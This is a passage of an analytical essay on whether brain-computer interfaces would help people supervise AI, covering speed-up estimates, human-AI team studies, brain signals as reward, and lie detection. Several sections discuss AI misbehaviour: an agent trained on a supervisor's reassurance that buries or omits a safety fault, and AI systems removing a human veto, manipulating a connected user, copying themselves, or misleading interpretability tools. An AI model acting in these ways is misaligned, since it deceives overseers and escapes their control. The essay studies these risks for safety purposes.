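This could save a good deal of time. Speaking the three requests at 150 words a minute would take about 19 seconds. If she read for 30 seconds and then spoke, she would need 49 seconds in all, so the headband would make her about 1.6 times as fast as speaking. Typing the requests at 40 words a minute would take 72 seconds on top of the reading, so the headband would make her 3.4 times as fast as typing. These are generous estimates, since people can talk about a chart while they look at it.

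They also depend on a setting she mentions in passing, which makes the decoder send her requests automatically, before she has seen them. Jiang argues that a decoded brain state counts as a person's expression only when she selects it, recognises it as hers and authorises it. A word active in her brain may be one of several she is considering, and she may be about to reject it. Checking the 48 words at a normal reading speed of 238 words a minute would take her another 12 seconds and reduce her advantage over dictation from 1.6 times to less than 1.2.

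With a decoder that made as many mistakes as today's, a user would have to check her requests before sending them. She could skip the check when a mistake would do little harm, as with the labels on a chart. But she should be especially careful to check the requests that matter most for safety, such as one to give a model access to the internet.

She can say less when the agent shares her background. Jiang points out that a short sentence conveys a lot between people who know the same history and are looking at the same thing. An agent that has worked on her project for weeks may need only "fix the legend", however it receives the message. Improving the agent's memory could therefore provide some of the speed expected from a decoder.

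### The time that reading and judging take

Making one stage of a job faster helps only as much as that stage contributes to the total time. Let f be the share of a supervisor's time that she spends expressing instructions, and let s be how many times faster a new device makes that stage. Her work as a whole then speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If expression becomes instantaneous, f/s falls to zero and the speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − f). A supervisor who spends 10% of her time on instructions would work 1.11 times as fast, and one who spends 40% would work 1.67 times as fast.

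Those figures assume that she types now. Dictation would already give her some of the gain, because speaking at 150 words a minute is 3.75 times as fast as typing at 40.

| Share of time spent typing instructions | Gain from dictation | Gain from instantaneous expression | Further gain over dictation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 times | 1.11 times | 1.03 times |
| 40% | 1.42 times | 1.67 times | 1.18 times |

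The share of time spent on expression depends on the work. Someone who types a 100-word instruction in two and a half minutes and then reads a 900-word answer at normal speed spends about 40% of her time typing. If the answer is 5,400 words long, the share is about 10%. These figures exclude the time she spends thinking about what she has read, which is where most of the effort should go if the answer is an assessment of whether a model is safe.

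Decker expects the share to fall as agents improve, because people give them a task and "they go work for a long while". This is right for somebody with one agent. Somebody running twenty agents has to instruct and review all of them, so her own time limits the work. The decoder would be more useful to her, but she would still have to read twenty sets of results.

Embiricos's remarks support this. He complained about typing speed, but he also said that people are still "bottlenecked" if they have to review all the code an agent writes. Lenny's Newsletter, whose host interviewed him, lists the shift of the bottleneck from building to reviewing AI-generated work as one of the topics. Embiricos proposed redesigning systems so that people don't have to write the prompts and agents validate their own work. That would make the work faster, but it would also remove the check that oversight is supposed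 to provide, unless people had some other reason to trust the agents' validation.

A device that only reads from the brain could still help a little with understanding. In Bashkansky's scene, the agent relabels the plots that confuse her, which, if it worked well, would save her time puzzling over badly presented results. But her confusion may be the first sign of an error in the work, and an agent that responds by making its explanation clearer might remove that sign without fixing the error.

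### A constant factor against steady growth

Even if a decoder made supervisors twice as fast, niplav objects, the benefit would be a constant factor, and it would be cancelled if the AI system they supervise became twice as large, fast or intelligent. A person at a keyboard can already do everything that a person with an interface could do, such as giving feedback or inspecting a neural network, only more slowly, so the interface offers no new way of making a system safe.

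If AI capability doubles every T months, an improvement by a factor of g lasts for

T × log₂ g months

With a doubling time of four months, a twofold gain lasts four months and a tenfold gain lasts about 13 months. The 1.67-fold gain from the earlier calculation lasts about three months, and the 1.11-fold gain lasts less than three weeks.

The four-month figure comes from measurements of task horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a reliability of 80%. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon in January would have a successor with a four-hour horizon in May.

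Growth in a model's time horizon is only a loose guide to how quickly supervision gets harder. The horizon measures the length of the tasks that the model can do, and a task that is twice as long may take much less than twice as long to check, because an engineer can run a finished program without reading every line. Checking may also take far more than twice as long if the model works in ways that she has never seen. The measurements come from tests with clear standards of success, which much real work lacks, and METR said in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. But niplav's argument does not depend on the precise number of months, only on the premise that AI keeps improving for longer than interfaces do.

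The gain might not be constant, since interfaces could also improve year after year. But a person's speed of thought would eventually limit the gain, unless the technology changed that too. Zheng and Meister expect machines that think at thousands of bits a second, so a supervisor who somehow managed 100 would still be well behind. They note that StarCraft tournaments already require programs to slow down to a human rate of action when they play against people.

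A few months can still be valuable. If the laboratory head's engineers could finish a safety assessment in October instead of January, she might learn that her model was dangerous before releasing it. By the same formula, a gain lasts longer when AI develops more slowly. If the doubling time were a year, a twofold improvement would last a year. Bashkansky allows for slower development. She says that how superhuman 2035 looks depends on how capable society decides to make its AI systems, and that people may choose to pace themselves. A faster interface would be more useful alongside such a slowdown than as a substitute for one.

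The interface may also reduce the time it is meant to provide. niplav points out that researchers who make AI more capable would use it too, and that speeding up their work and safety research equally gives safety no lead. In Bashkansky's scene, an AI researcher wears the headband while her agent improves a model. A company could reserve the technology for safety work, but niplav treats that as a special case, and Conduit's plans suggest a product for anyone who works with agents.

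niplav's own conclusion was mixed. Collecting the arguments raised niplav's estimate of the value of this research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, but left the view that other work, such as interpretability, has a much higher expected value.

### Faster orders and better control

Advocates also hope that a direct link would help people intervene in time. In *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, Burns proposes to explore interfaces for "real-time human oversight" and "faster intervention" within five years. Speed matters if an agent is about to do damage, but the choice between "stop" and "carry on" is only one bit. Even a slow typist can press a key in a fraction of a second, which is much less time than it takes to notice that something is wrong.

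A decoder might shorten that slightly. Jiang lists error signals among the states that recordings can pick up, and a system may be able to predict an action before the person makes it. The headband could then pause an agent as soon as its user felt alarmed. But this would work only if she was looking at the right screen and understood what she saw, and neither is likely with twenty agents working overnight.

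Thomas Oxley, co-inventor of an implant that reaches the brain through the jugular vein, thinks the approach misidentifies the problem. Robinson (2025), in *The brain implant revolution is here*, quotes him: "The problem isn't bandwidth, it's behavioural control." He expects that people will never understand every output or decision of advanced models, however much they enhance their own thinking, and says safety depends on governance and oversight. His view carries some weight because he would profit from the opposite one, although he is also criticising the sales pitch of a competitor, Neuralink.

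The laboratory head's situation supports him. She could send her model instructions instantly, and it would follow them for as long as the tests continued, but faster communication would not help her predict what it will do once it has wider access.

If an AI system tries to follow instructions, faster and fuller communication could prevent some mistakes. Many failures at work come from vague requests that nobody had time to clarify. An agent that could tell at once that it had misunderstood would waste less effort and might avoid some harm. But this benefit depends on the system already trying to follow instructions, and getting it to do so is the hardest part of alignment.

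### What words leave out

All the calculations so far measure thought by the text it would produce. Bashkansky's 2030 scene is more ambitious because she sends images she would struggle to describe. A photograph of a car takes up a few hundred thousand bytes, as Xie and Alanwar point out, while the word "car" takes up three. The word works because the listener already knows what cars look like, but it leaves out whatever was particular to the car the speaker had in mind.

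Putting something into words can also damage the speaker's memory of it. Xie and Alanwar describe a replication in which people watched a video of a face and some of them then described the face in words. Describing it 20 minutes later reduced correct identifications from a line-up by 16 percentage points across 22 laboratories, while describing it immediately reduced them by only 4 points across 31 laboratories. The same may not happen when an engineer describes a chart, but this is some evidence that typing out an impression has drawbacks beyond the time it takes.

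People also mean different things by the same word without realising it. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 distinct meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. There is presumably more room for misunderstanding with a word like "safe". If a decoder could convey which meaning a supervisor had in mind, it would give an agent information that faster typing could not. No decoder has done anything like this, since current systems learn to recover words and not the private meanings behind them.

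Sending thoughts without words would also make oversight harder in one respect. In the 2030 scene, no text passes between the headband and Codex, so neither the user nor anyone else can read what she told it to do. If the agent then deleted a database, an investigator could not easily establish whether she had asked for that, had only imagined it, or had thought of something else. Xie and Alanwar describe a 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents, after discovering that both were AI, switched from English to sounds that humans could not understand. They accept that machines have good reasons to do this, but warn that giving up language makes a system harder to audit, and recommend that models keep using it when they interact with the outside world. A headband could save a written version of each thought, but that record would omit whatever the words could not express.

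Writing to the brain would address reading and understanding, which take up most of a supervisor's time, but it probably would not save much of that time. Her eyes already deliver far more information than she can use, so another channel into the brain would not by itself let her understand more. Jiang argues that nobody could upload a skill such as playing the piano, because it depends on each person's hands, muscles and practice as well as their brain. Stimulation might still speed up the learning. Jiang leaves open whether a device could directly write facts or abstract ideas, which a supervisor would need far more than physical skills.

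Bashkansky hopes to make her brain as efficient and adaptable as it was when she was 18. In her 2035 scene, she thinks faster than ever, even with her AI switched off. This would speed up thought itself, so the limits on faster expression would not apply in the same way. But it would need a treatment that improves how the brain works, which a device that transcribes thoughts does not provide.

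## What a person adds when the machine is stronger

If the headband works perfectly, an engineer's instructions reach her agent the moment she thinks of them. But when the agent is better at the work than she is, the fast link helps only if she has something worth sending. She might judge some questions better than the agent does, know more about what people value, or be there simply to stop the agent.

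### Chess teams

Chess players learned early how much a person can add to a stronger machine. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he describes the idea of playing with a machine as a partner, in the hope of creating "the highest level of chess ever played". He tried it in 1998 in a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Both men consulted computers, and the match ended 3–3.

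Between 2005 and 2008, players could enter eight large "freestyle" chess tournaments with any computer help they liked. They called the human-computer teams centaurs. Two American amateurs with three computers won the first tournament, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines, and Kasparov credited their success to a better way of working with the programs. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024), centaurs consistently came first in these tournaments even though the programs were already superhuman. The players said it helped to know what their program was good and bad at.

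The centaurs' advantage was real but not large. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, 85 came from the freestyle tournaments. But the computers' mistakes were slightly smaller on average. This may be partly because one large set of computer games allowed more thinking time than the freestyle players had.

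By 2017 a computer playing alone could win a freestyle tournament, with the best centaur in third place. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use programs, has changed even more. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, explains how he used to win. In one game the programs of the time favoured castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame that his opponent could hold. He won with a rook move whose benefits came too many moves later for the programs to calculate. Programs based on neural networks have since removed most such weaknesses. Edwards became world correspondence champion with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws in many tournaments at around 98%.

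Keller cites the decline of centaur chess as a reason to doubt that people working with AI will reliably beat AI alone. He accepts that mind reading would help alignment research but isn't convinced that it would help much. The draws in correspondence chess are weaker evidence for his doubt about people working with AI than they look, because both players have strong programs. If the programs hardly ever make a losing mistake, neither player can show what she adds. The games also don't test a person with a program against a program alone.

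ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says the centaur is still the strongest player in the world. But the advantages it lists are a dedicated computer, a database of solved endgames and an opening repertoire deepened by years of machine analysis, all of which a program could use without a person. Programs are now much stronger than people. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that a program beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 at fast chess despite starting each game without one of its knights.

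Shoresh and Loewenstein used a chess simulation to test whether the weaker partner can still contribute. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateurs, with Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between their suggestions. The team's score was the share of available points it won against a third program. In the first test, Maia and Leela were almost equally strong.

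| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| The team, with a strong chess program as manager | 0.48–0.50 |
| The team, with a manager trained on the results of its games | 0.54 |
| The team, with an idealised manager that could simulate both partners and the opponent | 0.80 |

The trained manager was never given the rules of chess, yet it did better than the chess expert. One version of the expert would have scored 0.94 playing alone, but it was little better than weaker versions at choosing between its partners' moves. Judging when to trust which partner evidently takes a different skill from playing chess well.

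Shoresh and Loewenstein then made Leela stronger. The realistic managers still benefited slightly from having both partners when the gap was moderate, but not when it was larger. The idealised manager still did much better than Leela alone, though it rarely chose Maia's move. So Maia still made valuable suggestions on a few important moves, but the realistic managers couldn't identify which ones. A supervisor of a superhuman model may be in Maia's position, and sending her opinions faster would not help the model distinguish the good ones from the bad.

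### When a second opinion helps

Other kinds of work show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. To compare scores from different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly

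g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (g), a unit based on how widely individual scores vary. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. The team beat both by at least 0.46 when people were the stronger partner, but when the AI was stronger, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

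Two tasks from one of these experiments, with the same design and the same AI accuracy, make the difference clear.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision, so a poor judge of reviews could replace the AI's correct answer with a wrong one.

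Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put this reasoning into mathematical form for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, their shared answer stands. The team can then beat the AI only by handling disagreements well. If e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and o is the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overturns, the team is more accurate than the AI when

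c × e > o × (1 − e)

Suppose an engineer catches 60% of a model's errors and wrongly overturns 4% of its correct answers. If the model is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, she corrects 60 answers and spoils 36, a net gain of 24. If a better model is wrong in only 10 cases, she corrects 6 and spoils about 40, so she does more harm than good even though she is just as skilled as before. To help the better model, she would have to overturn fewer than about 0.6% of its correct answers.

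She may also check less carefully. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people were discouraged from correcting an AI that was much better than they were. They also found that people who tended to defer to the AI could still add something, as long as their errors differed enough from the AI's.

A headband might help here by picking up a faint doubt that the engineer would not bother to voice. This would raise c, but probably o as well, since people also feel vague doubts about correct answers. Only an experiment could show which effect was larger.

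A fast, continuous link may also make her errors more like the agent's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that research teams decide when people and AI should form independent judgements before they communicate. In Bashkansky's scene, the agent responds to its user's confusion every ten seconds, so she would have little time to form her own view before it changed the work. She might do better to take the headband off, read the assessment and write down what she thinks.

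*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments behind the 2024 findings predate today's leading language models and mostly used systems that sort things into categories. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since repeated the analysis with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, the teams again did worse than the better partner (g = −0.35).

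AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this second analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the analysis reached nearly the same conclusion as the first from almost entirely different experiments, so the result is less likely to be a fluke. Teams tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

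Adding a person has also clearly helped in some cases, despite the average. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with advice from a conventional planning algorithm and a language model. Their average score was about 10% higher than when either people or the language model worked with only the algorithm's help. People can therefore still improve on good automated advice in some work, though managing stock produces a clear score at the end, and most safety assessments don't.

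Human oversight can still be worthwhile. Vaccaro and colleagues agree that it is reasonable to aim for a human-AI team that outperforms people working alone when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or when the AI doesn't share human values. A laboratory might sensibly accept a few more ordinary mistakes from its engineers in return for a better chance of catching a catastrophic one. But the engineers would have to recognise the catastrophic mistake, and that would be harder if a model was deliberately hiding it than it was with the ordinary errors in these experiments.

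### Brain signals as feedback

A person may know what she wants even when she can't judge how to get it. For example, she could be unable to design a hospital but still know that she doesn't want to die in a corridor. Some researchers therefore hope that brain signals could teach AI systems about human values.

Developers already train models on people's ratings of their answers, but a person's choice between two answers gives the developer only one bit of information. A brain recording might also reveal that an answer amused her, made her slightly uneasy and struck her as disrespectful. Few people could report fifteen such reactions at once, and the extra detail might help a model learn why she preferred one answer to another. niplav, who considers this the most straightforward meaning of a merge, imagines an AI system that presents possible outcomes, reads from the person's brain how desirable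 each one seems, and looks for ways to bring about those she rates highest.

A developer would first have to find out what the brain signals mean. He could show people things that disgust or amuse them, record their brain activity and ask what they felt, but many of the relevant brain regions lie too deep for a headband to read easily. niplav also doubts that the brain keeps people's ultimate aims separate from their plans for achieving them. Asking for ratings on a finer scale, or measuring heart rate and pupil size, might be cheaper.

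The 2023 workshop went further and considered using widely available brain-computer interfaces to measure well-being across humanity, and recording people while they thought about good things so that the recordings could guide a model, much as a written prompt does now. The participants expected the approaches with the greatest potential benefit to be the hardest and slowest to develop, and feared that the hardware might arrive after AI systems that match people across most kinds of work. They were also unenthusiastic about "cyborgism", which interleaves human and AI thinking and is the closest of their categories to Bashkansky's scenes. They thought it would be slow and difficult to develop, with too little potential benefit to match. These were quick rankings by small groups, so they are little more than informed first impressions.

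### From evidence to target

A brain signal can be useful evidence about an AI system's work and still be a bad thing to train the system on. Imagine an agent that writes safety assessments and an engineer whose headband detects whether each one reassures her. Suppose that 80% of the assessments are sound, and that she feels reassured by 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. When she feels reassured, the probability that the assessment is sound is

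(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.92

Her brain response is an observation that has raised the probability from 80% to 92%. It isn't proof, but her employer can combine it with other evidence, such as a test by a second team.

Now suppose her employer also uses it as a reward, and trains the agent to write whatever reassures her most. The agent finds a serious fault in a model and could deal with it in several ways.

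| What the agent writes | Her reassurance out of 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It reports the fault on the first page | 2 | She delays the release |
| It mentions the fault on page 40, after a lot of good news | 6 | She may miss it |
| It leaves the fault out | 9 | She approves a dangerous model |

Training makes the behaviour that earns the highest score more common. If the agent sometimes omits faults by accident, and the omissions reassure her, training will reinforce them, even if the agent has no plan to deceive her.

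After a while, half the assessments might be flawed, and the flawed ones might reassure her 95% of the time. The same calculation now gives

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.49

The employee's reassurance used to be good evidence that an assessment was sound. It is no longer evidence at all, because her employer trained on it and so lost a useful warning. Training a model against a lie detector carries the same danger.

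Written ratings can go wrong in the same way, but the engineer can stop and think before she writes one. She might feel relieved by an assessment, notice that it leaves out one of the tests, and give it a low mark. If the reward comes straight from her brain, the agent gets it for her relief, before she notices the omission. But she can't easily inflate a brain signal out of politeness, as she might a rating.

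Liking something in the moment differs from approving of it on reflection. A person may laugh at a cruel joke and later wish nobody had told it. She may hate hearing that her model is dangerous and be grateful for the warning a month later. For most decisions about safety, developers should care about the judgement she would stand by after learning the relevant facts, and her recorded first reaction can easily be the opposite.

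Her employer could wait to record her brain until she had checked the assessment. But by then she could just write down her verdict, and the recording would add much less. I think her first reaction is most promising as a prompt for questions. If the headband detects unease, the system could ask what is bothering her and use her considered answer as the feedback.

A system's better knowledge of her values could even weaken her control over it. A system designed to learn what she wants has a reason to accept her corrections as long as they give it information it lacks. If it could predict her verdicts accurately, or was wrongly confident that it could, that reason would disappear. Its designers would need another way to make sure it still stopped when she told it to.

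### What a merge would mean

Advocates of a merge hope to avoid a struggle between people and machines. In *The Merge*, Altman predicted conflict if two species both wanted to be dominant and only one could be. He wanted "one team" whose members all cared about each other's well-being, and thought a merge was probably the best case. Musk told Wait But Why that AI could become another layer of the brain. The cortex, which does much of our planning, already works with the older limbic system, which is involved in emotion. An artificial layer might work with both.

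niplav calls this comparison "leaky", because the limbic system isn't a more intelligent rival of the cortex with different goals. A misaligned superhuman model could be exactly that to the person connected to it. Altman's picture has a similar gap. If all the members of the team already care about one another, the AI is aligned, and if they don't, a cable between them gives no obvious reason for them to start.

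niplav's more basic complaint is that nobody has explained what merging involves. Besides feeding a person's values into an AI system, niplav considers two other possibilities. People could take over the parts of the system's thinking that are most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, while the AI handles the short-term work. Or a person could have the power to overwrite the system's decisions.

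The best reply is that these proposals, unlike "merge", are specific enough to test. Researchers could build a system in which people make the long-term plans, then test whether it is safer and still useful. I expect trouble with the boundary between long-term and short-term planning, since a series of short steps can add up to a long plan that nobody approved. The meta-analyses also suggest that if the AI is the better planner, people would often make the results worse. But dividing the work seems more promising than having people and the AI both do all of it, and it doesn't require a brain implant.

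One commenter on niplav's essay proposed connecting people's brains to one another instead, using narrow AI only to translate between them. The commenter presumed that people are already aligned with human values on average. The proposal keeps powerful AI systems out of the merge, but even if the commenter is right about the average, it would be risky if the first people connected were unusually ruthless.

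### Keeping the power to say no

A person who is weaker than an AI system in every respect can still be useful if she can stop it. She needs to recognise trouble but doesn't need to know the right answer. niplav suggests that an interface might let her follow the system's reasoning as it happens and spot undesirable thoughts, such as an attempt to hide what it is doing. She could then intervene before the system acted.

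But if the system is misaligned and pursues its goal single-mindedly, her veto is an obstacle. niplav argues that such a system would have a reason to remove her, whatever its goal. An agent whose only goal was to finish a project, for example, would be more likely to succeed if nobody could interrupt it. niplav concludes that merging would help only if the AI was already aligned or did not maximise a goal in this way.

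A defender of the veto can answer that an agent may have a reason to remove someone but lack the ability. Engineers can put the off switch on a separate circuit, limit what the agent can reach and require a second person's approval for changes to the controls. They can also avoid building systems that pursue a single goal at any cost. These are good answers, but they support ordinary security and design rather than mind-reading, since the switch would protect the person just as well if she pressed it by hand.

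Connecting the system to her brain may give it new ways to get past her. If an interface can write to the brain as well as read from it, niplav warns, a misaligned AI could take control of the user and make her help it, perhaps by copying it to other computers. People have a lot of practice resisting manipulation through speech, but the brain did not evolve to withstand hostile signals sent directly to its neurons. Limiting the interface to a few bits and a small region of the brain might not be enough, since niplav doubts that the brain's parts are separate enough to contain the effects.

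The simplest defence is to build interfaces that only read. niplav agrees that this would prevent a direct takeover, although the AI could still learn about human psychology more quickly. Read-only interfaces would also rule out most of what people mean by a merge, including the fast learning that Bashkansky imagines for 2035.

Even if a device only reads from the brain, a model can still influence the person through her ordinary senses. As niplav points out, if she inspects a model with interpretability tools, a model that understood both her and the tools could arrange its internals to display something misleading, such as signs that it was suffering from its confinement. This could happen with or without a headband, but if the headband fed her reactions back to the model, the model would have a better chance of learning which displays misled her.

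### Competition from AI alone

The last of niplav's main objections is commercial. Once an AI system is better than people at most of a job, a person holds it back, partly because it has to translate unfamiliar ideas into terms she can follow. A company that removed her could work faster and more cheaply than one that kept her. The team results support this objection, since an AI that outperforms people on its own often does worse when a person makes the decisions.

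Advocates of enhancement could reply that the interface would also make the person more capable, and so less of a burden. niplav accepts some of this, but expects the gain to stay constant while the AI system keeps improving. A much larger gain would be dangerous in another way. The first people to become far more intelligent might be unable to cope with what they learned, or become "drunk with power", and nobody else would be able to correct them.

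A better reply is that companies can't always choose the fastest method. Governments can require human approval for dangerous decisions, and customers can refuse to buy from firms that remove it. Such a rule could keep people involved long after they had stopped improving the average result, provided that competitors in other countries followed it or couldn't sell to the same customers. Firms would then want their supervisors to work as quickly as possible, and might well buy them headbands. The headbands would also make it very easy for supervisors to approve everything, and firms would be tempted to let them.

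## How well lies can be detected in people

A lie detector has to be accurate enough for others to act on its result, even when the person tested wants it to fail. Without instruments, people are barely better than chance at telling truth from lies. *Deceptively simple* cites a meta-analysis of nearly 24,500 judgements, about 54% of which were correct.

The best-studied tests use the polygraph, fMRI, or a brain response called the P300. They record a reaction that often accompanies lying, and an examiner or a program infers the lie from it.

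### What the tests measure

A polygraph records signs of arousal, such as heart rate, breathing and sweating, while a person answers questions. Liars tend to show more arousal because they fear exposure, but an honest person may be just as afraid of being disbelieved. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence on security screening in the United States, adds that honest people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others think they are guilty. The head of an AI laboratory might well be presumed guilty in a hostile inquiry.

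The concealed-information test is designed to detect recognition instead. The examiner needs a detail that only someone involved in the crime would know, such as which piece of jewellery the thief took, and shows it among similar items. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a rise in voltage, called the P300, about a quarter to half a second after a person sees something that matters to her. Someone who stole a ring should therefore show a larger P300 to the word "ring" than to "watch", while an innocent person should respond similarly to both.

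Recognising the ring is not the same as lying about it, since a witness to the theft would recognise it too. Kim, Cheon and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Electroencephalogram-Based Deception Detection in Concealed Information Test under Low Stimulus Heterogeneity*, did not have their volunteers lie during the recording. The screen showed questions such as "Did you steal a ring?", but the volunteers only pressed a key to show whether the item was a banknote. Researchers sometimes overlook the difference between recognition and lying. *Neurophysiological Approaches to Lie Detection*, a systematic review, suggests that one can infer deception from the presence of a P300.

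Most fMRI tests look for mental effort. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* explains the underlying assumption that the truth comes to mind first and a liar has to suppress it. This conflict should raise activity in particular parts of the brain. An honest person might show the same activity if the question is hard or she is worried about how her answer will sound.

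Some liars may also find lying easy. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions* tested 32 adults with fNIRS, the light-based method that Conduit's headset also uses. Signals from brain areas involved in holding back a response identified people who seldom lied but not those who lied often, whom investigators presumably most want to find.

### Accuracy in the laboratory

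The National Research Council measured the polygraph's accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen honest person. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The median in the studies the council examined was 0.86, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91.

All 57 studies concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. The reviewers concluded that such tests do much better than chance but are far from perfect. They also concluded that accuracy outside the laboratory is almost certainly lower than these figures. Procedures and the people tested vary less in the laboratory than in real use, and in some field studies the examiner already knew the evidence in the case. The National Research Council also warned that accuracy may fall when people resist the test.

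Kim and colleagues tried to make the concealed-information test more realistic. Their 60 volunteers reached into boxes and identified rings, watches and other valuables by touch, and half also stole an item. Everyone had therefore handled all the items in the test, whereas in many experiments only the guilty know any of them. Among the thieves, the average P300 was 8.2 microvolts for the stolen item and 5.8 for the other items. Among the innocent, it was 6.1 for both.

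Even when group averages differ clearly, a test can misjudge many individuals. The standard method checks whether a person's responses to the stolen item are reliably larger than their responses to the other items. It cleared 97% of the innocent but caught only half of the thieves. A neural network trained on other people's recordings caught 77% of the thieves and also cleared 97% of the innocent. Only 30 innocent people were tested, all in their twenties, and each method cleared 29 of them, so the true rate of false accusations could easily be a few times higher.

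Studies of fMRI lie detection often claim an accuracy of 90% or more, but *Integrating Brain Science and Law* notes that these figures come from willing and fairly relaxed participants. *Historical Techniques of Lie Detection* describes a study with worse results, in which no area of the brain was accurate enough to identify individual lies, and the most promising area worked for 71% of participants. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* reports that the results of fMRI tasks are also unstable, correlating at only about 0.4 when researchers repeat them, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

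*Polygraphy and functional magnetic resonance imaging in lie detection* (Langleben et al., 2016) compared two of the methods directly. The University of Pennsylvania's *Detecting concealed information* describes how each participant secretly wrote down a number from three to eight, then answered questions about it in a scanner and on a polygraph. There were 28 participants, according to Health Imaging's *The honest truth*. Experts reading the scans were 24% more likely to find the number than experts reading the polygraph charts. In 17 cases, at least two of the three experts on each method settled on a number, and the combined answer was always right. The result is promising for using the methods together, but hiding a number at an experimenter's request is very different from hiding a secret that could end one's career.

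### When few people are lying

If liars are rare, even a very accurate test can flag more honest people than liars. Suppose a test correctly classifies 90% of liars and 90% of honest people, and an employer gives it to 10,000 staff, of whom 1% are lying. It flags 90 of the 100 liars and 990 of the 9,900 honest people, so only 90 of the 1,080 people it flags, or about 8%, are lying.

In general, let p be the base rate, the share of people who are lying. If the test flags a share s of the liars and a share f of the honest people, then the share of flagged people who are lying is

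(p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 0.01, s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this gives 0.083. The same test is much more informative when there is already good reason for suspicion.

| Share of people lying | Share lying among those flagged | Share lying among those cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

The neural network in Kim and colleagues' study wrongly flagged one of 30 innocent people. If 1% of the people screened were guilty, about 19% of those it flagged would be guilty. If it had wrongly flagged one more person in the study, that figure would be 10%. The experiment is therefore too small to establish whether the test would be tolerable for screening.

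The National Research Council worked through a similar example with 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it expected the polygraph to achieve, and compared a sensitive setting of the test with a strict one.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
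| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 |

The sensitive setting wrongly flags about 200 loyal employees for each spy it finds. The strict setting misses eight of the ten spies, even though it classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly. A test that passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time. Customers therefore learn very little when a company advertises its lie detector with a single accuracy figure.

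Testing the flagged people again would help if the errors in the two tests were independent. In the example with 100 liars, 90 liars and 990 honest people fail the first test. A second test with 90% accuracy would flag 81 of those liars and 99 of those honest people, so 45% of the people who failed twice would be lying. But an honest person who failed the first test because she was frightened will probably be more frightened at the second. A different kind of test might avoid this. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine methods, but found no serious investigation of whether combining them works.

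The reviewers thought that polygraph screening might still deter spies or prompt confessions, because both depend on what people believe about the test rather than its accuracy. However, officials who also believe the test is accurate may relax their other precautions. The reviewers advised against relying on the polygraph to screen employees. The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories had prompted the review, ended the practice of screening people without specific cause in October 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

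### The Semrau case

In 2012 an American appeals court ruled against letting a jury hear the results of an fMRI lie detector. Lorne Semrau, who owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, faced charges of overbilling public health insurance. He said he had billed in good faith, and offered brain scans as evidence. *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012) sets out the court's reasons.

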